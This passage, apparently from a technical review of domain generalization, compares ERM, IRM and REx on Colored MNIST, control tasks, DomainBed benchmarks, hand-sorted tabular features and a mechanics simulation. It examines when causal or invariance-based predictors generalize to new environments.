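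They also ran a random search over 340 combinations of hidden layer size, learning rate, penalty on large weights, training length, strength of the REx or IRM penalty, and when that penalty increased. With the best settings for each level of imbalance, REx handled greater covariate shift than IRM did. They again chose settings by test accuracy, so the comparison indicates what each method can reach, not what a user without test data would get.

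The results are more mixed for the share of successful settings, meaning those where test accuracy was above 50% but below training accuracy. REx often had more successful settings when the imbalance parameter was below 0.5, and IRM often had more when it was above 0.5.

The condition on training accuracy excludes networks that learn the reverse of the colour rule. Such a network classifies only 15% of the training images correctly but 90% of the test images, which is better than any shape rule can do. REx produced more of these degenerate results at high values of the imbalance parameter, and they would have ranked as its best results if judged by test accuracy alone.

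### Control tasks with copied state variables

The second planted feature comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act by trial and error to obtain rewards. Krueger and colleagues used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. Normally, the agent receives the state of the simulated body, a list of numbers. In the modified tasks, it receives

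(s + ε, η·s′)

where s is the state, ε is noise with variance 0.01, and s′ is an exact copy of one or two of the state variables. The factor η is 1 and 2 in the two training environments and 3 in the test environment. The copies contain no noise, so they are better than the noisy readings for predicting rewards, but their scale changes between environments.

The agent learned with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. A separate part of the network predicted the next three rewards from the next three actions, and its training also shaped the representation. Krueger and colleagues chose the penalty's strength and timing on one task, swinging up a pole on a cart, then evaluated each method once on two other tasks, walking and spinning an object with a finger, with ten random seeds each. REx got higher rewards than IRM and ERM in the test environment.

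This is a sounder procedure than the one for Colored MNIST, because the two evaluation tasks played no part in the tuning. But the result doesn't follow from the linear theory. Suppose the agent only had to estimate a single state variable with mean zero and variance 1, using weight a on the noisy reading and b on the copy. The risk is

(a + b·η − 1)² + 0.01·a²

With η equal to 1 and 2, the errors due to scale are equal and opposite in the two environments when 2a + 3b = 2. REx uses this balance and returns a ≈ 0.92 and b ≈ 0.06, almost the same as ERM. IRM returns a ≈ 0.99 and b = 0. At η = 3, the risk is 0.0152 for REx, 0.0136 for ERM and 0.0099 for IRM, the reverse of the order we would expect from the experiment. REx's advantage in the experiment must therefore come from something this simplified version leaves out, such as the nonlinear network or an agent collecting its own training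 data.

### Label noise that differs between environments

All these tasks keep the noise in the target fixed across environments. The workshop version of REx says that REx may fail when the amount of label noise differs between environments and that IRM can handle such differences, but it gives no figures for this. The claim about IRM holds in regression under the conditions worked out for the three-variable model, but it doesn't carry over to binary labels.

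Suppose the labels in Colored MNIST are flipped 25% of the time in one environment and 10% of the time in the other. For an image of a high digit, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.75 in the first environment and 0.90 in the second. As in the earlier example with a binary target, the noise changes the target's mean given its cause, so the shape rule fails IRM's constraint. It also fails the REx condition because its error rates differ between the environments, at 0.25 and 0.10.

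REx and IRM can even end up relying only on the spurious feature. If colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both training environments, the probability of the label given the colour is the same in both, and so is the colour rule's risk. For predictors with log-odds u·S + w·C, equal risks require u = 0, so REx uses only colour. Colour is also the only informative representation that satisfies IRM's original constraint. If colour later disagrees with the label 90% of the time, both methods classify only 10% of the images correctly.

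ERM does much better in this example. Shape suggests the wrong label for 17.5% of the pooled training images and colour for 20%, so when the two disagree, ERM gives the label suggested by shape a 54% probability. It therefore always predicts the label suggested by shape and is correct for 75% or 90% of the images, depending on the flip rate.

If colour's error rate also differs between environments, as it does in the original Colored MNIST, neither shape nor colour satisfies IRM's constraint, and only a constant prediction does.

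If IRM compared decisions instead of probabilities, it would accept the shape rule, because the best decision given the shape is the same at both flip rates. But it would also accept the colour rule in the original task and so lose its protection there, because the best decision given both features is to follow colour in both training environments.

### Uniform label noise and memorisation

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain how label noise can make ERM rely more on a spurious feature when the model is large enough to memorise its training data. They study noise at the same rate in every environment, so their work doesn't test rates that differ between environments.

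They consider a linear classifier with stable features, spurious features and a very large number of irrelevant ones. The irrelevant features let the classifier memorise individual examples. Without label noise, the stable features predict the label perfectly, and the spurious ones agree with it for a share γ of the examples. Label noise then flips a share η of the labels. (This η is unrelated to the scale factor in the control tasks.)

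Several classifiers fit such data perfectly, and gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights. A classifier that uses the stable features has to memorise only the flipped labels, a share η of the data. One that uses the spurious features has to memorise a share

γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η)

The difference is (1 − γ)(1 − 2η). Multiplied by the number of examples n and an average cost C of memorising one example, it gives the extra weight that the spurious classifier needs for memorisation. Qiao and Low prove that the spurious classifier has the smaller total weights, with high probability, if the stable relation needs larger weights than the spurious one by at least this amount:

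n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)·C

With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, the spurious classifier has to memorise ten more examples than the stable one if there is no noise, but only five more if η = 0.25. This difference shrinks with more noise and grows with more data.

Their simulations with these values of n and γ agreed with this. Label noise raised the test error much more for the minority of examples that contradict the spurious features than for the majority. More data lowered both errors, even with noise.

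The incentive to use colour is even stronger in Colored MNIST, because colour depends on the label after flipping. A network that relies on shape has to memorise an average of 25 out of every 100 training images, compared with 15 for a network that relies on colour.

Qiao and Low also argue that IRM, V-REx and group DRO, unlike ERM, resist label noise during training. This resistance helped in synthetic tasks with considerable noise and a strong spurious link, but gave no clear advantage on real data. It is also not enough to make a method reject a spurious feature. Group DRO resists noise in their analysis, yet it scored only 22.3% on Colored MNIST.

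### When to switch on the penalty

On Colored MNIST, the performance of both REx and IRM depends heavily on when the penalty becomes strong. Krueger and colleagues got their best results by keeping the penalty weak for about 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then increasing it sharply and cutting the learning rate proportionally. Increasing the penalty gradually on an exponential schedule gave significantly worse results, although accuracy was still above 50%.

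A strong penalty from the start tends to produce a constant prediction. A network that gives every image a probability of 0.5 has equal risks, and rescaling its log-odds of zero changes nothing, so both penalties are zero. For IRMv1, the route from there to the shape rule leads over a barrier. If the log-odds are u·S, the slope in the IRMv1 penalty is

u·(σ(u) − 0.75), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

This is zero at u = 0 and again at u ≈ 1.10, where the network has the correct confidence of 75%. In between, its square rises to about 0.004. With λ = 10,000, which is within the hyperparameter search range, the penalty reaches about 41 in each environment. Moving from the constant prediction to the shape rule reduces the risk by only 0.13, so gradient descent is unlikely to cross the barrier. It can avoid the barrier if the network learns to use shape before the penalty increases.

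The V-REx penalty does not obstruct learning from shape alone, because every predictor that uses only shape has equal risks across environments. The difficulty is probably that networks learn colour first. After a few epochs of ERM, accuracy was 85% in training and 15% at test, close to what a rule based only on colour would give. Accuracy on greyscale images kept improving afterwards, so the network was still learning about shape. If the V-REx penalty is already strong when the network has learned little except colour, the easiest way to equalise the risks is to make less confident predictions.

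Waiting too long, on the other hand, lets the model memorise individual images. Colour and shape together can't give more than 85% accuracy on the training environments, so any accuracy above that must come from memorisation. ERM was already above this limit, at 87.4%.

Once a network has memorised its training data, both penalties are nearly zero. If it assigns 99% probability to the correct label of every training image, its risk is 0.01 in both environments, so the variance of the risks is zero. The IRMv1 slope is about −0.046, and its square is 0.002. The same network may still rely on colour to classify new images. In the long plain ERM training run mentioned earlier, both penalties fell by many orders of magnitude over about 25,000 epochs.

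Krueger and colleagues suggest a way to choose when to increase the penalty without using test data. They measured the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on held-out images with the same average link between colour and label. The best time to increase the penalty was when this gap began to grow, which is when memorisation starts. They developed this rule from the same Colored MNIST runs that support it, and they acknowledge that it needs testing on another task. The rule covers only the timing of the penalty, so a user still has to choose its strength.

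## Results on real datasets

In Colored MNIST, the researchers know which link differs between environments because they built that difference into the data. In real datasets, the environments are different places, groups of people or styles of picture, and nobody has a complete list of how they differ.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

DomainBed is a software suite for comparing methods that train on several environments and predict in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) used it to compare ERM with thirteen other methods on seven image datasets. Scores from earlier papers were hard to compare because those papers had used different networks and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn for testing. They gave every method the same network on each dataset and 20 random hyperparameter settings for each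 test environment, and trained 58,000 models in total.

Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on the four datasets that needed the least compute and took the other scores from an early version of the benchmark. They chose settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, without using the test environment. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
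|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

ERM, IRM and V-REx score about the same, even on Colored MNIST, where IRM and V-REx had beaten ERM by about 50 points when tuned on the test environment.

A score of 52% on Colored MNIST is an average over three choices of the hidden environment, so it does not mean that the methods were guessing. When the environment with reversed colours is hidden, a network that follows colour scores 10%. When either of the others is hidden, the training data include the reversed colours, so colour is nearly useless on average and ERM learns shape, which gives at most 75%. The mean of 10, 75 and 75 is 53, so all three methods probably still followed colour when the reversed environment was hidden.

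The published version of the benchmark tests V-REx on all seven datasets and compares three ways of choosing settings. The first uses held-out images from the training environments. The second, leave-one-out, trains on all but one of the training environments, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment. The third uses images from the test environment, which is not valid but shows what better tuning could achieve.

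| Settings chosen on | Method | Colored MNIST | PACS | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | ERM | 51.5 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| | IRM | 52.0 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 65.4 |
| | V-REx | 51.8 | 84.9 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 65.6 |
| Leave-one-out | ERM | 36.7 | 83.0 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 63.2 |
| | IRM | 40.3 | 81.5 | 41.2 | 33.5 | 62.0 |
| | V-REx | 36.9 | 81.3 | 37.3 | 33.4 | 60.6 |
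| Test environment | ERM | 57.8 | 86.7 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 68.7 |
| | IRM | 67.7 | 84.5 | 50.5 | 28.0 | 66.9 |
| | V-REx | 67.0 | 87.2 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 68.2 |

Validation on held-out training images works well only if the test environment resembles the training environments. Leave-one-out validation assumes that all environments, including the test environment, are drawn from one population.

Leave-one-out fails badly on Colored MNIST because only two environments are available for training. Holding one out leaves only one, and V-REx then has no penalty because a single risk has no variance. When one of the two training environments has reversed colours, a network that learns colour in either scores 10% or 20% on the other. A network that learns nothing scores 50%, so the procedure ranks settings that fail to learn above settings that learn colour. ERM's 36.7% is the mean of 50%, 50% and 10%.

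When settings are chosen on the test environment, IRM and V-REx beat ERM by nine to ten points on Colored MNIST, but they have no such lead on real images. V-REx is half a point ahead of ERM on PACS, which is within the error, and behind it on the camera-trap photographs of Terra Incognita. Both methods are more than ten points behind on DomainNet. Poor tuning can therefore explain their tie with ERM on Colored MNIST, but not why the penalties fail to help on real images.

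Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three procedures. But in their table, CORAL, which aligns the statistics of the representation across environments, averages 65.0 under leave-one-out, compared with 63.2 for ERM. They report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one had a larger effect, raising ERM's average by about 3.7 points. Both networks are small by current standards, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest.

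The researchers also question the datasets. PACS consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and they see no reason why a network trained only on photographs should recognise cartoons. IRM and REx also have little to correct unless a dataset contains a feature like colour, which predicts the label well in training and misleads in the test environment, and it is unclear whether these datasets contain one.

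### Tabular data sorted by hand

The columns of a table have known meanings, so people can judge which of them are causes of the target. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used this to test the stability argument without relying on a method to find the causes. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from a benchmark called TableShift. For each task, they sorted the features with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner:

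- A causal feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects it.
- The arguably causal set contains the causal features, features that affect the target but may also respond to it, and features that plausibly affect it.
- An anticausal feature is almost certainly an effect of the target, and it is hard to argue for the reverse.

In the diabetes task, the four causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, current smoking, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attacks, strokes and health insurance are anticausal. (Treatment is expensive, which gives people with diabetes a reason to get insurance.)

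The table describes six other tasks. The last column gives the number of causal features, arguably causal features and all features.

| Task | Test environment | Some causal features | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | Age, sex, race, place of birth | 4, 15, 23 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | Disability, age, place of birth | 11, 21, 26 |
| Voting | The South | Registration, age, education | 8, 36, 54 |
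| Hypertension | Overweight or obese people | Age, former smoking, diabetes | 5, 14, 18 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | Age, sex, weight | 5, 1445, 7491 |
| Answering a problem correctly | Other schools | Skill tested, type of problem | 9, 13, 15 |

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks. They tuned each one over 50 trials, using held-out data from the training environments.

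In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new one. The models with arguably causal features came next, and those with only causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

The drop in accuracy between environments was not generally smaller with the causal features either. It was significantly larger than with all features in seven tasks and smaller in only one, death in hospital, where the causal model always predicted the majority label. In 15 tasks, the drop with the arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the drop with all features.

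Five tasks had anticausal features. Models using only these features predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely poorly in the new environment. Yet adding the anticausal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

IRM and REx need at least two training environments with enough data. Eight tasks met this requirement. On these tasks, neither method ever did better than standard models using the arguably causal features. Their accuracy was typically between that of standard models using the causal features and those using the arguably causal features. IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of one of these two sets of standard models in three tasks, and REx's in four.

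Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found a representation similar to the hand-picked causes, or may have had little predictive power. The type of model may also matter, because the comparison group included boosted trees, which often do well on tabular data, whereas IRM and REx train neural networks.

ICP returned a non-empty set of causes in only one of the six tasks where it could run. This is consistent with the algebra, where ICP returned the empty set for most kinds of change, but we can't tell from it which kind occurred.

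Because sorting the features was partly a matter of judgement, the researchers repeated the comparison after removing single features from the causal set, adding single features to the arguably causal set, and drawing 500 random subsets per task. The conclusion held, apart from a few exceptions in the task of predicting whether students answer problems correctly. There, removing the feature for the skill that a problem tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy at new schools. That skill is clearly a cause of whether a student answers correctly, so this exception isn't evidence in favour of causal features.

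### The reply of 2025

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these results don't contradict causal theory. They examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift (a change in the target's distribution given the features), which give one value per feature. Machlanski and colleagues chose three tasks in which using all features had a large advantage. In these tasks, many features classed as causal or arguably causal were among those that shifted most, while many of the others shifted little or not at all. In the income task, for example, place of birth and race shifted a lot. They conclude that either features were misclassified or unmeasured common causes were present.

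The plots are useful evidence that the chosen features do not have a stable relation to the target, but there are other possible reasons for the instability. Place of birth can affect income through education and occupation, which are only in the arguably causal set. A model that uses only the causal features therefore includes an indirect cause but omits the steps in between. The relation between birthplace and income can change if people from the same birthplace have different occupations in New England than elsewhere, even if pay depends on occupation in the same way everywhere.

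A shift in the target's distribution given a single feature is also weak evidence about the target's mechanism, because the stability argument concerns the distribution given all the target's direct causes. Suppose Y = A + B plus noise, where A and B are independent causes, and the mean of B rises by 1 in a new environment. The mean of Y given A also rises by 1, although the mechanism of Y is unchanged. If the plots condition on one feature at a time, they don't distinguish this case from a change in the mechanism.

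Machlanski and colleagues support their argument with a simulation:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

They call x the causal feature and r the non-causal features. They train linear models on data with s = 1 and test them with s = 1 and s = −1. The model with all features performs best when s stays at 1, and the model with only x performs best when s changes to −1.

In this equation, however, r helps generate y, so r is also a cause. Changing s changes the mechanism that generates y, which must stay fixed for the stability argument to hold. The simulation therefore shows only that dropping a feature helps if its coefficient reverses, regardless of which feature is called causal. Suppose there is one r, both coefficients are 1, and the features and noise are independent with variance 1. When s becomes −1, the error is 5 with both features and 2 with x alone. If the coefficient of x reverses instead,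 the error is 5 with both features, 6 with x alone, and 2 with r alone.

The three-variable model demonstrates the same point better. If all variances are 1 and the equation for the effect changes from X2 = Y + N2 to X2 = −Y + N2, the risk of the predictor X1/2 + X2/2 rises from 0.5 to 3.5, while the causal predictor's risk stays at 1. So Machlanski and colleagues' conclusion is correct for effects of the target, although their simulation doesn't contain any.

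They explain the tabular results by arguing that many non-causal features were stable across the environments in the data, so dropping them lost useful information. This is plausible and fits the gain from adding anticausal features. It fits less well with the two tasks where anticausal features did extremely poorly on their own, unless those failures came from a change in how common each label was.

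### Which premises fail

The causal features in these tasks are not a complete set of direct causes. For diabetes, they include education, former smoking, sex and marital status, but leave out body weight and inherited risk. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their cautious sorting may exclude relevant causes. The arguably causal set is more complete, but may include effects of the target. We therefore cannot rely on either set to give the causal predictor.

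Some environments also differ in a cause that is hard to learn about from the training data. In the hypertension task, nobody in training is overweight and everyone in the test environment is, so no method can learn how much being overweight raises the risk. This acts like a changed intercept in the target's equation. When the intercept changed in the three-variable model, the causal predictor did worse than one that also used the target's effect. An effect of the target reflects the change, which may be why anticausal features helped.

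The target's mechanism may also really differ between domains. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. Social scientists generally don't expect a causal effect to be the same size everywhere. The odd result for the tested skill may be another example, if schools teach some skills better than others.

Even if all the premises held, the causal predictor could do worse in every comparison with a mild shift. In the three-variable model with v1 = vY = 1, for example, X1/2 + X2/2 has a lower risk than the causal predictor when v2 is below 3. Nastl and Hardt report that in their simulations, too, the causal features were best only after a strong shift.

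The stability claim is about the worst case over large interventions, not the average over the collected environments, so the 16 tasks don't refute it. They do show that the claim was a poor guide to choosing features for these datasets.

Mild shifts alone probably can't account for the results. If only the features' mechanisms or noises changed, and the target's noise were the same at every input, the causal predictor's risk would not change. But in seven tasks, the models with causal features lost more accuracy than those with all features. Missing causes or a change in the target's mechanism could explain this.

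A drop in accuracy is a crude test of whether a rule is stable. If a model always predicts the most common label, its accuracy equals that label's share, so a drop only reflects a change in that share. A model with the correct probabilities can also lose accuracy when a new environment has more borderline cases. A more direct test would take people with the same values of all the causal features and compare how often the target is positive in each environment.

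Nastl and Hardt give a simple theoretical explanation for the success of using all features: if all environments are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in every other. This holds under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the features, but not in general. The environments of Colored MNIST contain the same combinations of shape, colour and label in different proportions, so each is a positive reweighting of the others. But the best classifier in the training environments associates each colour with one label, and the best classifier in the test environment associates it with the other.

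### A regression task with known physics

In a physical simulation, the researcher knows how the target arises. *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) turns images of handwritten digits into stiffness maps of a square block of material. The background has stiffness 1 and the digit has stiffness up to s. A numerical simulation stretches the block in both directions, and the target is the resulting change in its elastic energy. A network has to predict this change from the 784 stiffness values.

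The training environments have s = 100 and s = 90. The researchers classify two test environments, with s = 75 and s = 50, as covariate shift. They classify two more, with s = 25 and s = 10, as mechanism shift, because a softer digit deforms with its surroundings instead of behaving almost like a rigid body.

They compared ERM with IRM, REx and inter-gradient alignment (IGA), which penalises differences between the gradients of the risks. They tuned the penalties on held-out data from the training environments, but excluded penalties too weak to affect training, so the methods couldn't just reproduce ERM's results. The table gives the root mean squared error of the averaged predictions of 15 networks. The simple network has only fully connected layers. The last column gives the best of the three penalised methods, chosen after the results were known, so it slightly overstates their performance.

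| Network | Test s | Standard deviation of the target | ERM | Best penalised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 75 | 48.2 | 55.5 | 39.9 (IRM) |
| Simple | 50 | 44.9 | 92.5 | 44.2 (IRM) |
| Simple | 25 | 37.9 | 110.2 | 56.3 (IRM) |
| Simple | 10 | 31.4 | 71.6 | 35.4 (IRM) |
| Convolutional | 75 | 48.2 | 22.5 | 8.8 (REx) |
| Convolutional | 50 | 44.9 | 35.8 | 7.9 (REx) |
| Convolutional | 25 | 37.9 | 42.9 | 7.7 (REx) |
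| Convolutional | 10 | 31.4 | 31.2 | 10.6 (REx) |

The standard deviation is the error we would get by always predicting the test environment's mean, if we knew that mean. ERM with the simple network does worse than this in all four environments. REx with the convolutional network does much better, and its error hardly grows as s moves away from the training values. On a second dataset, made from letters, IGA is usually, but not always, the best method.

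These are the clearest gains for REx and IRM outside tasks with planted spurious features, but probably not because the methods found the causes. Every stiffness value is a cause of the energy, and none is an effect. The same physical equations hold for every s, so the energy is the same function of the stiffness values in all the environments. In this report's terms, even the "mechanism shift" is a covariate shift, just further from the training data. The target has no noise, so REx's main weakness can't appear.

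In theory, IRM has no advantage under covariate shift, but it helped the simple network. It also had lower error than ERM on held-out data from the training environments (16.5 compared with 20.9), so it may have helped partly by reducing overfitting, as an ordinary regularizer would. The penalties may also have made the networks less sensitive to small differences in s, which barely affect the energy when s is large.

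Yuan and colleagues built a third pair of tasks around sampling bias. They selected examples so that the block's total stiffness rose with its energy in 98% of the training data and fell as energy rose in the rest. The test environments either had the negative relationship or used unselected examples. With the convolutional network, IRM and REx did not improve on ERM on either dataset, and IGA improved the results only slightly on the digits.

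The total stiffness and the energy are both functions of the stiffness map, so the selection depends only on the input and again produces a covariate shift, even though the link looks like the kind of spurious link that IRM and REx should remove. A network that learns the physics well enough does not need the total stiffness as a shortcut. On the digits, replacing the simple network with the convolutional one reduced ERM's errors from 27–30 to 11–13, a larger reduction than any penalty produced with the convolutional network.

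### What comparisons of real environments can show

A comparison on real data can show which predictor was more accurate in a particular new environment. With enough environments, it can also provide estimates of the average and spread of the errors in similar environments. It can't show how a predictor would do under changes that are larger than those in the tested environments or of a different kind.

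A change in error also doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose the causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 2 in the three-variable model. The variance of the target's noise may have doubled, the coefficient of X1 may have doubled, or a hidden cause may have shifted the target's mean by 1. The causal rule is still the best one based on X1 in the first case, but it needs a new slope in the second and a new intercept in the third. Labelled data from both environments can distinguish these cases, but can't show whether the intercept moved because of a hidden cause or because the target's own mechanism changed.

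Such data can refute the claim that a set of features has a stable relation to the target, by showing that the relation differs between environments. If it does, at least one of these assumptions is false: that the features include all the direct causes, that no hidden common cause interferes, and that the target's mechanism is the same across environments. We can't tell which without knowing how the environments differ.

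We can learn more when we know what changed. Nastl and Hardt describe a study of hospital records by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on data from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008, the hospital replaced its information system, which changed how staff recorded measurements. Models that used the raw records became much less accurate, while models that used expert-defined groups of measurements, each describing one bodily quantity, remained surprisingly accurate.

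This was an intervention on how the features were recorded, at a known date. Nastl and Hardt think it may support causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. But grouping would also help if the quantities were effects of the patient's illness, because it undoes the change in recording either way.

In another of their examples, hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death below that of other patients. A model trained on the hospitals' records would rate patients with asthma as low-risk. The model was meant to choose patients for treatment at home, where those with asthma would not receive the care that had protected them. Here we know in advance which intervention separates the two environments, so we can tell that the link between asthma and survival will not carry over.
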